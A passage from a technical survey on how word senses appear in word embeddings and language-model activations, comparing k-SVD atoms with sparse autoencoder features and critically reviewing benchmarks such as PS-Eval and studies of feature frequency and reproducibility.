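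A single activation is more like the topic vector c in the random-walk model than like a word vector. The dot products of c with the word vectors determine which words are likely, and a language model similarly predicts the next token from the dot products of its last activation with an output vector for each token. Arora and colleagues reported that the topic at a typical place in a text seemed to be a combination of about three or four atoms, and left the implications for future work. This is the closest their paper comes to what sparse autoencoders do now, because it splits up a context rather than a word. However, their topic vector does not represent grammar or word order, whereas an activation must contain whatever the model needs to predict the next token.

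Activations also give a dictionary more evidence about senses. k-SVD could separate the senses of *tie* only by comparing its vector with those of other words. An SAE can also compare the activations for *tie* in different sentences, since the clothing part is present in some and absent from others.

### Features for a word in a context

The invented table has one feature for the word *tie* and another for match results, but a dictionary could combine them into one feature for *tie* in match reports. Bricken and colleagues found many such features in their one-layer model and called them token-in-context features. One responded to *the* in mathematical text and made words such as *denominator* and *theorem* more likely to come next. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to *the* in different contexts.

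These features can look like word senses, but they are more like Arora's atoms, which can also be narrower than a sense. For example, a hundred features for *the* would not correspond to a hundred different meanings of the word.

The L1 penalty encourages such combinations. Suppose the directions for the word *tie* and for match results are at right angles, and both features have a strength of 1. Together they add 2 to the penalty. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions can rebuild the same vector with a strength of √2, about 1.41. If the two original features often occur together and the dictionary has room for another feature, combining them lowers the penalty without increasing the error.

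In small dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found features that seemed to respond to every occurrence of a single token, such as a *P* at the start of a word. In larger dictionaries, these split into features for the same token in different contexts. So the size of a dictionary can affect whether it has one feature for *tie* or several, even if the language model stays the same.

### How the senses separate, layer by layer

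Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to each token's vector. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP then processes each token's vector separately. Because layers add to the vector, the mixture of senses from the input embedding remains in the activation unless a later layer cancels it. In the match sentence, the activation for *tie* may still contain some of the clothing sense in the early layers.

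Elhage and colleagues suggested that sorting out the different readings of a token could explain why neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. The token *die*, for example, is a verb in English and an article in German. Each reading of a particular token is rare, and their small networks used the most superposition for rare features.

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, followed this process in BERT, which reads the words on both sides of a token. They used nonnegative sparse coding, as Zhang's group had for word embeddings. They learned one dictionary for the activations of all 12 layers, so they could follow the same direction through the model.

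One direction responded to the word *left*. In the input layer, the examples with the highest coefficients included a man who left his family, the left wing of a party and a left halfback. By layer 2, most of the top examples were about leaving, and by layer 4 all of them were. The researchers also tested the direction on the Brown corpus, in which people had tagged every word's part of speech. In the input layer, its average coefficient was the same whether or not *left* was a verb. In layer 4, they could identify the verbs from the coefficient alone with an F1 score of 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained to tag parts of speech.

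This is good evidence that context changes the activation within a few layers, but weaker evidence about senses, because the tags record only parts of speech. One of the top examples in layer 2 describes what was left of a tropical storm. There, *left* is also a form of the verb but means "remaining". The comparison with BERT also favours the single direction, since the classifier using that direction only had to handle one word.

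Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs in sentences that people had labelled with WordNet senses. They measured how similar the MLP neurons' responses were for four kinds of word pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | *tie* (match) and *tie* (match) | *tie* (match) and *tie* (clothing) |
| Different words | *tie* (match) and *draw* (match) | *tie* (match) and *river* |

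To compare the effects of spelling and meaning, they calculated

R = (same word, different meaning − different words, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different words, different meaning)

where each phrase stands for the average similarity of those pairs. R is above zero if sharing a word makes the responses more similar than sharing a meaning does. In GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers, it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. In BERT it fell from 0.66 to 0.21. Meaning thus matters more in later layers, but R stayed above zero in every model they tested. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. Synonyms rarely have exactly the same meaning or occur in the same kinds of sentence, however, so this test probably exaggerates the effect of spelling.

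The separation may also shrink again near the end of a model. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the activations for a word in two sentences that gave it different meanings. The table shows the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, for words with unrelated meanings. The figures are means for GPT-2 small and medians for the other two models:

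| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The researchers also converted each layer's activation into a prediction of the next token. These predictions grew further apart all the way to the late layers, even as the activations became more similar. If this is right, a low cosine distance in a late layer doesn't mean the model has lost the difference between the senses.

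The experiment doesn't isolate meaning very well. One example sentence is "The bank of the river was muddy". All three models process text from left to right and only *The* comes before *bank*, so *river* cannot affect the activation at *bank*. The researchers also kept only pairs for which the model's predictions differed, which guaranteed some difference.

As a control, they compared words in reordered sentences, such as *cat* in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The distance was much smaller, with a median of 0.22 in the middle layers of Llama. But the reordered sentences contain the same words, while the sentences for *bank* share little besides that word. A better control would compare a word used with the same meaning in two unrelated sentences.

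### PS-Eval: does the strongest feature change with the meaning?

Each item in the Word-in-Context dataset, which Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados published in 2019, has two sentences that share a word, plus a label for whether the word has the same meaning in both. Minegishi and colleagues used this dataset to build a test for sparse autoencoders called PS-Eval. They kept only pairs whose shared word is a single token in GPT-2 small. This gave them 1,112 pairs, and the word has the same meaning in half of them.

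Each test pair consists of two sentences that share a word. For each sentence, the SAE takes the language model's activation for that word, and the feature with the highest value is recorded. The SAE gets the pair right if this top feature is the same in both sentences when the word has the same meaning, or different when the meaning is different.

They reported several measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all pairs that the SAE gets right.
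- Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top feature.
- Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different top features.
- Precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that also have the same meaning.
- F1 combines precision and recall.

A publicly available SAE for GPT-2 small had an accuracy of 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Its recall was 94% but its specificity was only 38%, which means the top feature stayed the same in 62% of the pairs where the word's meaning changed. The top feature often seems to represent the word itself, or something else that doesn't depend on the meaning.

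The researchers also trained their own SAEs with different expansion ratios. The ratio is the number of features divided by the number of entries in an activation, which is 768 for GPT-2 small. The table gives the accuracy:

| Expansion ratio | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.1% | 49.8% |
| 16 | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| 32 | 65.9% | 63.7% |
| 64 | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| 128 | 65.8% | 66.9% |

Minegishi and colleagues concluded that the benefit of extra features levels off at a ratio of about 64. That is true of layer 4, their default, but accuracy in layer 6 was still rising at 128. The difference between 64 and 128 in layer 4 is about ten pairs, which could easily be chance. The test shows that very small dictionaries do worse, but it can't show which size is best.

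Sparsity itself helped. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty scored lower on accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

### Do better autoencoders separate meanings better?

Researchers have designed alternatives to the basic ReLU autoencoder that rebuild activations more accurately for a given number of active features. JumpReLU sets every feature below a threshold to zero, and TopK keeps only the k strongest. On PS-Eval, both did worse than plain ReLU. These are the best F1 scores for each design, leaving out an older version of JumpReLU:

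| Design | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.762 | 0.751 |
| JumpReLU | 0.667 | 0.620 |
| TopK | 0.655 | 0.632 |

ReLU did best in both layers, but the ranking of the other two depended on the layer. Minegishi and colleagues took the results as a warning that improving the usual trade-off between error and sparsity doesn't necessarily make features more meaningful.

The warning is reasonable, but F1 is a poor measure for ranking the designs. An SAE that had the same top feature for every occurrence of a word would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.667, without distinguishing any meanings. Neither JumpReLU nor TopK beat that score. The best JumpReLU result in layer 4 came from an SAE that behaved almost exactly like this, with a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.50. TopK with k = 384 had the highest precision of any design, 0.69, but it had the same top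 feature in only 62% of same-meaning pairs, compared with 90% for ReLU. Its low F1 therefore doesn't show that it confused different meanings more often.

Specificity is misleading in the other direction. An SAE that chose its top feature at random would almost never choose the same one twice, so its specificity would be close to 1, although its accuracy would be 50%. The finding that SAEs separate meanings better from about layer 6 of GPT-2 small is based on specificity, but in the table of expansion ratios, accuracy was lower in layer 6 than in layer 4 for four of the five sizes. The top feature may change more often in deeper layers partly because it becomes less consistent, even when the meaning stays the same.

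The same doubt applies to PS-Eval's comparison of the parts of a layer. SAEs trained on the output of attention had higher specificity than those trained on the MLP's output or on the layer's full activation, but a lower F1. Attention probably helps to separate meanings, since it brings in the surrounding words, but PS-Eval isn't strong evidence for this.

### What the top feature leaves out

The criterion also ignores every feature except the strongest, so an SAE could represent the meaning correctly in its second-strongest feature and still fail. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested comparing all the active features in future work. The limitation is serious for their own SAEs, which were not very sparse. With ReLU and a ratio of 32, an average of 531 features were active for each token, whereas Arora's group allowed five atoms per word.

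The SAE could also pass for the wrong reason. To see what the top features represented, the researchers calculated which tokens each one made more likely. For *space* in a sentence about astronauts, these included *flight*, *shuttle* and *gravity*, which fit the meaning well. For *ball* in the sense of a dance, the top two were *oons* and *istics*, which complete *balloons* and *ballistics*. The SAE got this pair right because a ball in a game had a different top feature, but the feature for the dance seems to represent the word's spelling.

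By default, the researchers trained their SAEs on the Word-in-Context sentences themselves. When they trained on general web text instead, recall was higher and precision was lower. The default scores may therefore not predict how an ordinary SAE would perform, although the public SAE for GPT-2 small had similar accuracy.

As with WordNet, some of the labels are debatable. One label counts an open space in a jungle and the space between someone's teeth as the same meaning. An SAE with separate features for clearings and small gaps would be scored wrong on this pair, although a person might reasonably make the same distinction.

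### Other models, and features that ignore meaning

Other public SAEs scored close to chance on PS-Eval, with 51% accuracy for one trained on the very small Pythia 70M and 52% for one trained on Gemma-2-2B, which is much larger than GPT-2 small. For Gemma, the top feature changed in 30% of different-meaning pairs and 26% of same-meaning pairs, so it had almost nothing to do with the word's meaning. The researchers tested only layer 20 of Gemma's 26 layers, and a late layer may be a bad place to look if the senses move closer together again. The result therefore doesn't show that SAEs work worse on larger models.

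Ait Hou and Hwa examined all of a word's active features, not just the strongest. They called a feature sense-blind for a word if it was active for both meanings and its average strength differed between the two by less than half a standard deviation. This classification is rough because each meaning had about ten sentences. Between 18% and 36% of the active features were sense-blind, depending on the layer and the model. A dictionary with four times as many features gave similar results. Although they compared neurons in models with up to 70 billion parameters, they tested SAEs only on GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M.

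They took these figures as evidence that SAEs fail to separate word form from meaning. But some features ought to be sense-blind. In the invented table for *tie*, the features for the word itself and for singular nouns are correctly active in both sentences. If an activation's features all apply at once, a feature for the word can be active alongside one for its meaning. A sense-blind feature is a problem only if no other feature distinguishes the meanings, or if someone mistakes it for a feature that does.

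The second mistake does happen. Ait Hou and Hwa found a feature in GPT-2 small that was sense-blind for 232 of their words, including *foot*, *church* and *cell*. An automatically generated label described it as a feature for intensifying adjectives and adverbs about sound or scale, but it was active on 47.5% of all inputs. They concluded that it represents word form. That also seems unlikely, because a feature that responds similarly to hundreds of different words can't identify any of them.

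## How does frequency decide which meanings can be found?

Rare meanings are harder to find than common ones, both in word embeddings and in language models, but for different reasons. In a word embedding, a rare sense contributes only a small part of the vector. In a language model's activation, it can be present at full strength, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has few examples from which to learn a feature for it.

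### Two rules for the weight of a rare sense

Arora and colleagues published two different rules for how much weight each sense has in a word's vector. Suppose that a word has two senses, and that one is r times as common as the other. In 2016, the group made 100 artificial words, each by merging two real ones, and worked out how much of each original vector the new vector contained. The commoner word had a weight of about 1, and the rarer one had a weight of about

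1 − 0.5 log₁₀ r

In the 2018 version, the weights are the senses' shares of the word's occurrences, r/(r + 1) and 1/(r + 1). The last two columns give the rarer sense's weight as a fraction of the commoner one's:

| r | Weights, 2016 | Weights, 2018 | Fraction, 2016 | Fraction, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 and 0.50 | 0.91 and 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 1 and 0.15 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
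| 100 | 1 and 0 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The 2016 rule gives a weight of zero at r = 100 and negative weights beyond that, so it makes sense only for smaller ratios, as Arora's group noted. Below about r = 95, it gives the rarer sense more relative weight than the 2018 rule does.

The choice of rule greatly affects how rare a sense sparse coding can find. With 2,000 atoms, a sense whose cosine with the word's vector is below about 0.2 is hard to tell from noise. If the two sense vectors are at right angles and equally long, the rarer sense reaches that threshold when the other is about 5 times as common under the 2018 rule, and about 39 times as common under the 2016 rule. So the rarest sense that sparse coding could find would make up about 17% of a word's occurrences under the 2018 rule and 2.5% under the 2016 rule.

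### Where the logarithm comes from

The 2016 rule is based on PMI, which the dot products of word vectors approximate. Call the commoner word w₁, the rarer one w₂ and the merged word w. Suppose that the context word c occurs near w₂ but never near w₁. Merging doesn't change how often c occurs near the word, but w is 1 + r times as common as w₂ was. Therefore

PMI(w, c) = PMI(w₂, c) − log(1 + r)

For a context word that occurs only near w₁, the same reasoning gives

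PMI(w, c) = PMI(w₁, c) − log(1 + 1/r)

With r = 10, the rarer word's PMI values fall by 2.4 and the more common word's by only 0.1. The vector that best fits these reduced values is approximately a weighted sum of the two original vectors, where a larger reduction gives a word a smaller weight. The rarer sense loses much less weight than it would if weights were proportional to frequency, because PMI is a logarithm and dividing by 11 inside it subtracts only 2.4.

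But in real text, c also occurs near w₁ by chance. Suppose c occurs near w₂ 100 times as often as chance predicts, and near w₁ exactly as often as chance predicts. With r = 10, it occurs near the merged word (10 × 1 + 1 × 100) / 11 = 10 times as often as chance predicts. The PMI falls from log 100 to log 10, which is half its original value, the same as the 2016 weight. With r = 100, it falls to 15% of its original value instead of zero.

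The result also depends on how distinctive the contexts are. If c occurred near w₂ only 10 times as often as chance predicts, about a quarter of its PMI would remain at r = 10. A rare sense with its own technical vocabulary should therefore be easier to find than an equally rare sense that occurs in general text, so a rule based on frequency alone can only be approximate.

The 2018 proof gets proportional weights by applying a linear map to the word's average context. But more frequent words have longer vectors in the random-walk model behind the proof, which gives a reason to doubt those weights. A merged word is more frequent than either of its parts, so its vector should be longer than both, at least if topics spread equally in all directions. Proportional weights give a weighted average of the two vectors, which can't be longer than the longer one. Weights of 1 and 0.5 can produce a longer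 vector.

The 2018 pseudoword test gives a little evidence that the predicted lengths were wrong. For GloVe with 10 merged pairs, the average cosine between predicted and trained vectors was 0.91. If the predicted and trained vectors had been the same length, the squared error would have been about 0.18 of the predicted vector's squared length, but it was 0.29. The paper doesn't report whether the trained vectors were longer or shorter than predicted.

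The choice of rule also affects the test in which Arora's group used atoms to sort passages by sense, because the group treated a word's coefficients as proportional to the probabilities of its senses. For a word with two senses, one 10 times as common as the other, the 2016 rule would give the rarer sense a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/11. The paper's explanation of this step still mentions "the logarithm in the theorem statement", although the 2018 theorem doesn't contain one.

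### Which senses can a classifier find?

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues experimented with WIKI-PSE, a dataset based on Wikipedia links, with 550 million words of text and about 276,000 labelled nouns and names. A small neural network identified a word's classes best from an equal sum of its class vectors, less well from its trained vector, and least well from a sum with weights proportional to frequency. The 2016 rule would predict this order for all but the rarest senses.

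The results depended on dominance, the share of a word's occurrences that belong to a given class. Recall, the share of true classes that the network found, dropped sharply below a dominance of 0.3 for trained vectors and below 0.4 for the proportional sums. In a proportional sum for a word with two classes, a dominance of 0.4 gives the rarer class 0.67 times the weight of the other. If a class needs the same relative weight to be found in trained vectors, then the rarer class has a relative weight of about 0.67 there at a dominance of 0.3. The 2018 rule predicts 0.43 and the 2016 rule predicts 0.82. This estimate is rough because the drops are gradual and some words have more than two classes, but it suggests that the true weight lies between the two predictions.

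Recall also fell for rare classes in the equal sums, although less sharply, and was still about 90% at a dominance of 0.3. Every class has the same weight in those sums, so something other than low weight must cause this drop, such as too little text to train a good vector for the class.

More text doesn't necessarily help. On a smaller set of 13,000 words, public GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion words had an F1 of 0.685, compared with 0.715 for the researchers' own vectors and 0.767 for equal sums. The GloVe text may have used the words in different proportions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of text. But if a sense makes up 5% of a word's occurrences, ten times as much text gives ten times as many examples of it without changing its share.

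### Can a vector reveal that a word is ambiguous?

Yaghoobzadeh's group also trained classifiers to tell from a word's vector whether the word had one class or several. Half the words had one class, so guessing would be 50% accurate. A classifier given only the word's frequency was 64.8% accurate, presumably because common words tend to have more meanings. A neural network given the word's vector was 81.2% accurate, and nearly 100% accurate for words with six or more classes.

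The vectors contain information about frequency, so some of the network's 81.2% may come from frequency rather than from detecting several meanings. But the frequency baseline did much worse. The network also got 97.1% right with equal sums and 81.1% with proportional ones, which suggests that most of its mistakes on ordinary vectors involved words whose other meanings were rare.

On ordinary language tasks, giving rare senses more weight made the results slightly worse. The table gives the scores on four tasks:

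| Task | Proportional sum | Trained vector | Equal sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of person, place or thing in a sentence | 65.4 | 64.6 | 61.6 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 72.0 | 71.4 | 68.8 |
| Opinion or factual statement | 89.4 | 89.2 | 87.9 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 71.5 | 71.3 | 71.3 |

For example, *Friday* is usually a day, but it can also refer to Friday Mountain. With the two senses weighted equally, a program classified *Friday* as a location in a sentence about an announcement made on a Friday. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues concluded that common tasks rarely need rare senses, and called for harder tests that require them. A vector can therefore score well on standard tasks even if its rare senses are almost impossible to recover.

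### Directions that encode frequency

Frequency also affects the vectors because some directions represent how common a word is. Words like *the* and *and* occur in almost every context, so they dominate an average of context vectors, whatever the topic. For example, Arora's group sorted 1,000 passages containing *access* into five clusters. The words nearest to the centre of one cluster were *and*, *a*, *to* and *the*. After they applied the matrix A, which turns average contexts into word vectors, the nearest words were *access*, *accessible*, *allowing* and *provide*. The direction that A shrank most had *with*, *as* and *the* among its nearest words.

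Some of this information remains in the trained vectors. Mu and Viswanath found that a word's position along the two strongest directions they identified depended strongly on its frequency. Removing the strongest directions and the average vector also improved the correlation with human similarity ratings. Averaged across seven sets of ratings, the correlation, multiplied by 100, rose by about 1 point for word2vec and 2.4 for GloVe. The largest gain was for GloVe on a set of rare words, from 46.4 to 52.0, although GloVe's score fell on one set.

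The gain on analogies was only 0.4%. Mu and Viswanath suggested that subtracting one word vector from another already cancels some of what the vectors share.

Directions that represent word frequency can also make senses harder to find. If each word is limited to five atoms, any atom that represents its frequency leaves fewer for its meanings. Arora's group discarded atoms that too many words used, and some of these may have represented frequency.

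Word vectors also share some structure that does not come from frequency. In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, Mimno and Thompson (2017) trained 50-dimensional vectors on a small collection of Wikipedia text. The skip-gram vectors all pointed in roughly the same direction, and a word's frequency made little difference to how closely its vector followed that direction. In GloVe, by contrast, common and rare words were clearly separated.

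The cone forms because skip-gram pulls each word vector towards the context vectors of real neighbours and pushes it away from those of random words. At first, each push is about as strong as each pull, so with five random draws per neighbour, the pushes outweigh the pulls five to one. The word vectors move to one side of the space and the context vectors to the other. When Mimno and Thompson increased the number of random draws from 1 to 15, the word vectors pointed more strongly in their shared direction.

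This means that a direction shared by every word may be a by-product of training, with no connection to meaning or even to frequency. It is consistent with Mu and Viswanath, who found that frequency was reflected in the directions that remained after they subtracted the average vector.

### How common must a concept be to get a feature?

Researchers have measured how common a concept must be before an SAE trained on a language model learns a feature for it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE.

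They then tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. For each concept, they gave the model a short text that mentioned it and took the five most active features at the last token. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any of the explanations specifically described the concept. Common elements almost always had a feature, while rare ones usually did not.

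In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature at a frequency slightly below

1 / (number of features in use)

Only about 12 million of the 34 million features in the dictionary ever activated, so its threshold was slightly below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By this estimate, a dictionary would need about a billion features that activate to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

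Common concepts come first because a feature reduces the total error by the amount it removes each time it is active, multiplied by how often it is active. If that amount is about the same for every concept, the best dictionary of N features represents the N most common concepts. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the Nth most common concept is proportional to 1/N, which would explain why the frequency threshold falls as the dictionary grows. Templeton's group also speculated about a connection with Zipf's law.

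k-SVD counts each word in the vocabulary once, however common it is, so sparse coding of word embeddings doesn't have the same bias. A topic gets an atom if enough different words share it, whereas a concept gets a feature if it occurs in enough tokens. A single very common word could therefore have many features of its own but would be unlikely to get its own atom.

How often a word takes a given sense also matters less for an SAE. Suppose that *tie* occurs once in every 20,000 tokens and means a drawn match 10% of the time. A dominance of 0.1 is well below 0.3, so the sense would probably be hard to find in an embedding. But the sense would still occur once in every 200,000 tokens, which is 60 times the threshold frequency for the largest dictionary. Other words for match results would activate the same feature, so the feature would be even more common.

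This comparison is an extrapolation. Templeton and colleagues chose concepts whose names had few other common meanings, because they measured frequency by searching for the name. Even so, *lead* was a problem, since most of its occurrences have nothing to do with the metal. They also couldn't tell whether the threshold came from the SAE's training text or the language model's, because the two were very similar.

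Information may be present even when it has no feature of its own. The researchers gave the example of New York City, which features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could identify together. Similarly, an ordinary word vector may contain a sense that has no atom of its own. But larger feature dictionaries did find features for rarer concepts, whereas adding atoms to an embedding's dictionary can't increase the weight of a rare sense in the word's vector.

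### Features for common tokens

Very common tokens can also take up features that might otherwise represent something more interesting. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated that 35% to 45% of the features in a widely used SAE for GPT-2 small mainly helped to reconstruct the activations of common single tokens. The SAE also reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones. A common token often had a feature to itself, while rarer tokens with similar meanings shared one.

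This may help explain why the strongest feature often stayed the same when the meaning changed in Minegishi and colleagues' tests of ambiguous words. If a common token has its own feature, that feature can be the strongest one whatever the token means.

Dooms and Wilhelm gave the SAE a separate table with one vector for each token:

x ≈ b + t_w + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here t_w is the vector for the current token w, and the rest is the same as in an ordinary SAE. At the start of training, t_w is the activation that the language model computes for the token without any preceding text. It is much like a word embedding, since *tie* has the same t_w in every sentence. The features only have to represent how the activation in a particular sentence differs from t_w.

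With the table, fewer than 5% of features responded strongly to any single token on its own, and the SAEs were about 25% sparser at the same reconstruction error. In a blind comparison of TopK SAEs, the researchers rated the complexity of 20 features per SAE on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meanings). The average rose from 1.7 without the table to 3.0 with it. The sample was small, and they didn't test whether the new features separated the senses of ambiguous words, although the method seems well suited to doing so.

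### Learning from few examples

Even if a dictionary has room for a rare concept, training may be slow to find it. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, showed why. Training adjusts a feature's direction only when the feature is active. In a simplified case with one feature, the average change is proportional to

p × (target − d)

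where p is the share of tokens on which the feature is active, d is its current direction, and the target is the direction it should have. A feature that is active on one token in 1,000 therefore learns 100 times as slowly as one that is active on one token in 10.

Their method in effect divides the change by p, so rare and common features are learned at the same rate. The full version also accounts for features that are active together. On artificial data with known features, it found rare features with few misses or false alarms. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched a set of public SAEs at identifying concepts from single features after about 6 million training tokens, while the public SAEs were trained on 8 billion. It also kept improving as the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 524,000 features, whereas the other methods mostly levelled off.

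The method also changes how the program chooses which features are active, so the results for Gemma don't show how much of the improvement came from rare features. But the results suggest that some concepts are missing because of how SAEs learn, not only because the concepts are rare. The k-SVD algorithm doesn't have this problem, because it refits each atom directly from the words that use it, however few there are.

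Rarity may also cause problems for image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an SAE trained on pictures of birds that had no feature for purple underparts. None of the four images retrieved for that concept showed them. The paper attributes this to the shortage of examples, which is plausible, but a single case does not test that explanation.

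Rarer features aren't necessarily less reliable once they exist. *C²R* (2026) examined features for the first letters of words in Gemma-2-2B. Such a feature sometimes fails to activate because a more specific feature takes its place, a problem known as absorption. For example, an S feature might be inactive on *snake* if the dictionary has a separate feature for snakes. Absorption was no more common for rare letters such as Q, J and X than for common ones, and if anything it rose slightly with frequency (rank correlation 0.40 across the 26 letters). But words beginning with Q are far more common than the concepts near Templeton's threshold, so this result may not apply to very rare features.

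### Features that are active on many tokens

At the other extreme, some SAE features are active so often that they hardly seem sparse. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines a feature as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent a quantity that can vary above and below its average. k-SVD could represent the same quantity with a single atom, because its coefficients can be positive or negative.

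*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had already found similar pairs in GPT-2 small and suggested that they resulted from a failure of training. Sun's group tested this by removing all the directions that the dense features covered from the activations, then training a new SAE, which learned very few dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense ones still appeared. The dense features therefore reflect something in the language model's activations and are not just an accident of training.

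Some of these features resemble the frequency directions in word embeddings. One pair closely matched the direction in which the activations varied most. In the early layers, others distinguished nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as *the* and *in*. The latter group includes the most common words in English, so the features that distinguish it probably also track frequency, although the researchers tested only parts of speech.

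Other dense features have no counterpart in a word embedding. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text, which helps predict a full stop, for example. Some in the last layers make words beginning with a particular letter more likely to come next. Another pair affects the model's confidence in its predictions, which rose when the pair was removed. So although removing the strongest shared directions usually improves word embeddings, doing the same to a language model could remove information it uses.

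Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features. Some may be mixtures of several sparse features. Others may cover the right part of the space without matching the directions the model uses. The same problem arises when splitting the vector of *tie* without any other words for comparison. If two features are active on most tokens, there are few examples of one without the other, so sparsity is much less useful for separating them.

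## Is there one right dictionary?

Sparse coding starts from random directions, and a researcher chooses how many it learns. If changing either produced a completely different dictionary, the dictionary would reflect the starting directions and their number more than the vectors. In both word embeddings and language models, many directions reappear every time, but many others don't.

Arora and colleagues ran k-SVD five times, each from a different random start. About two-thirds of the atoms in one run had a near-duplicate (a dot product above 0.85) in the others. The merged set had 2,376 atoms, not many more than the 2,000 from a single run, and the researchers took this as a sign that 2,000 was about the right number.

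The overlap is good evidence, because two unrelated directions in 300 dimensions almost never have a dot product of 0.85. The size of the merged set is weaker evidence. If the remaining third of the atoms had been different in every run, merging would have produced about 4,700 atoms. The researchers removed atoms that had no dot product above 0.2 with any atom from another run, but with 8,000 atoms to compare against, even a random direction would often pass that test. They probably also merged atoms with dot products below 0.85, so the final number depends partly on their cut-offs.

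Overlap at one size also doesn't show that the size is right. That would require comparing it with the overlap at 1,000 or 4,000 atoms. Other groups chose sizes from 225 to 4,058 atoms for their own word vectors.

### How many features recur?

Researchers have repeated this experiment with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two SAEs one-to-one so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if matching by direction and matching by encoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both matchings.

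Two later studies compared only the directions, but across more runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs for each setting and required a match in both of the others for a feature to count as stable.

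| Vectors | Directions learned | Active per vector | Minimum cosine | Share that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 2,000 | up to 5 | 0.85 | about 67% |
| Pythia 160M | 33,000 | – | 0.7 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | – | 0.7 | 30% |
| GPT-2 | 16,000 | 64 | 0.7 | 52% |
| Pythia 70M | 8,000 | 64 | 0.7 | 64% |
| Pythia 70M | 8,000 | 128 | 0.7 | 56% |
| Pythia 70M | 8,000 | 256 | 0.7 | 3% |

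The atoms did best, even though their matches had to meet the highest cosine threshold. The tests differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but a shortage of data can't explain why the SAEs did worse. Arora's group had about 30 word vectors per atom, whereas the SAEs for Pythia 160M had about 240,000 activations per feature. Dictionary size and the number of features active at once are more likely reasons. Paulo and Belrose found that increasing either reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

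Features found in only one SAE can still make sense to a person. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well in an automatic test. The closest match in the other SAE responded to short fragments inside longer words. Even among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

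More training data makes features more reproducible, but only up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features closely matched those of the larger run when the SAE was trained on 5 million tokens, and 29% did with 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the one trained on 500 million. So good reconstruction is a poor guide to whether another run would find the same features. In Gerasimov's experiments, the share of features that almost never recurred levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

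### Different directions in the same space

Two runs can produce different individual features that cover the same part of the space. An earlier section showed that the two senses of *tie* span the same plane as their sum and difference, so either pair can rebuild the vector. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in SAEs. The features that rarely recurred were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and they covered closely matching spaces in different runs.

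To test this explanation, the researchers made artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the directions were random, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. So crowding features into a small space is enough to make them unstable, although this doesn't prove that crowding causes all the instability in real models.

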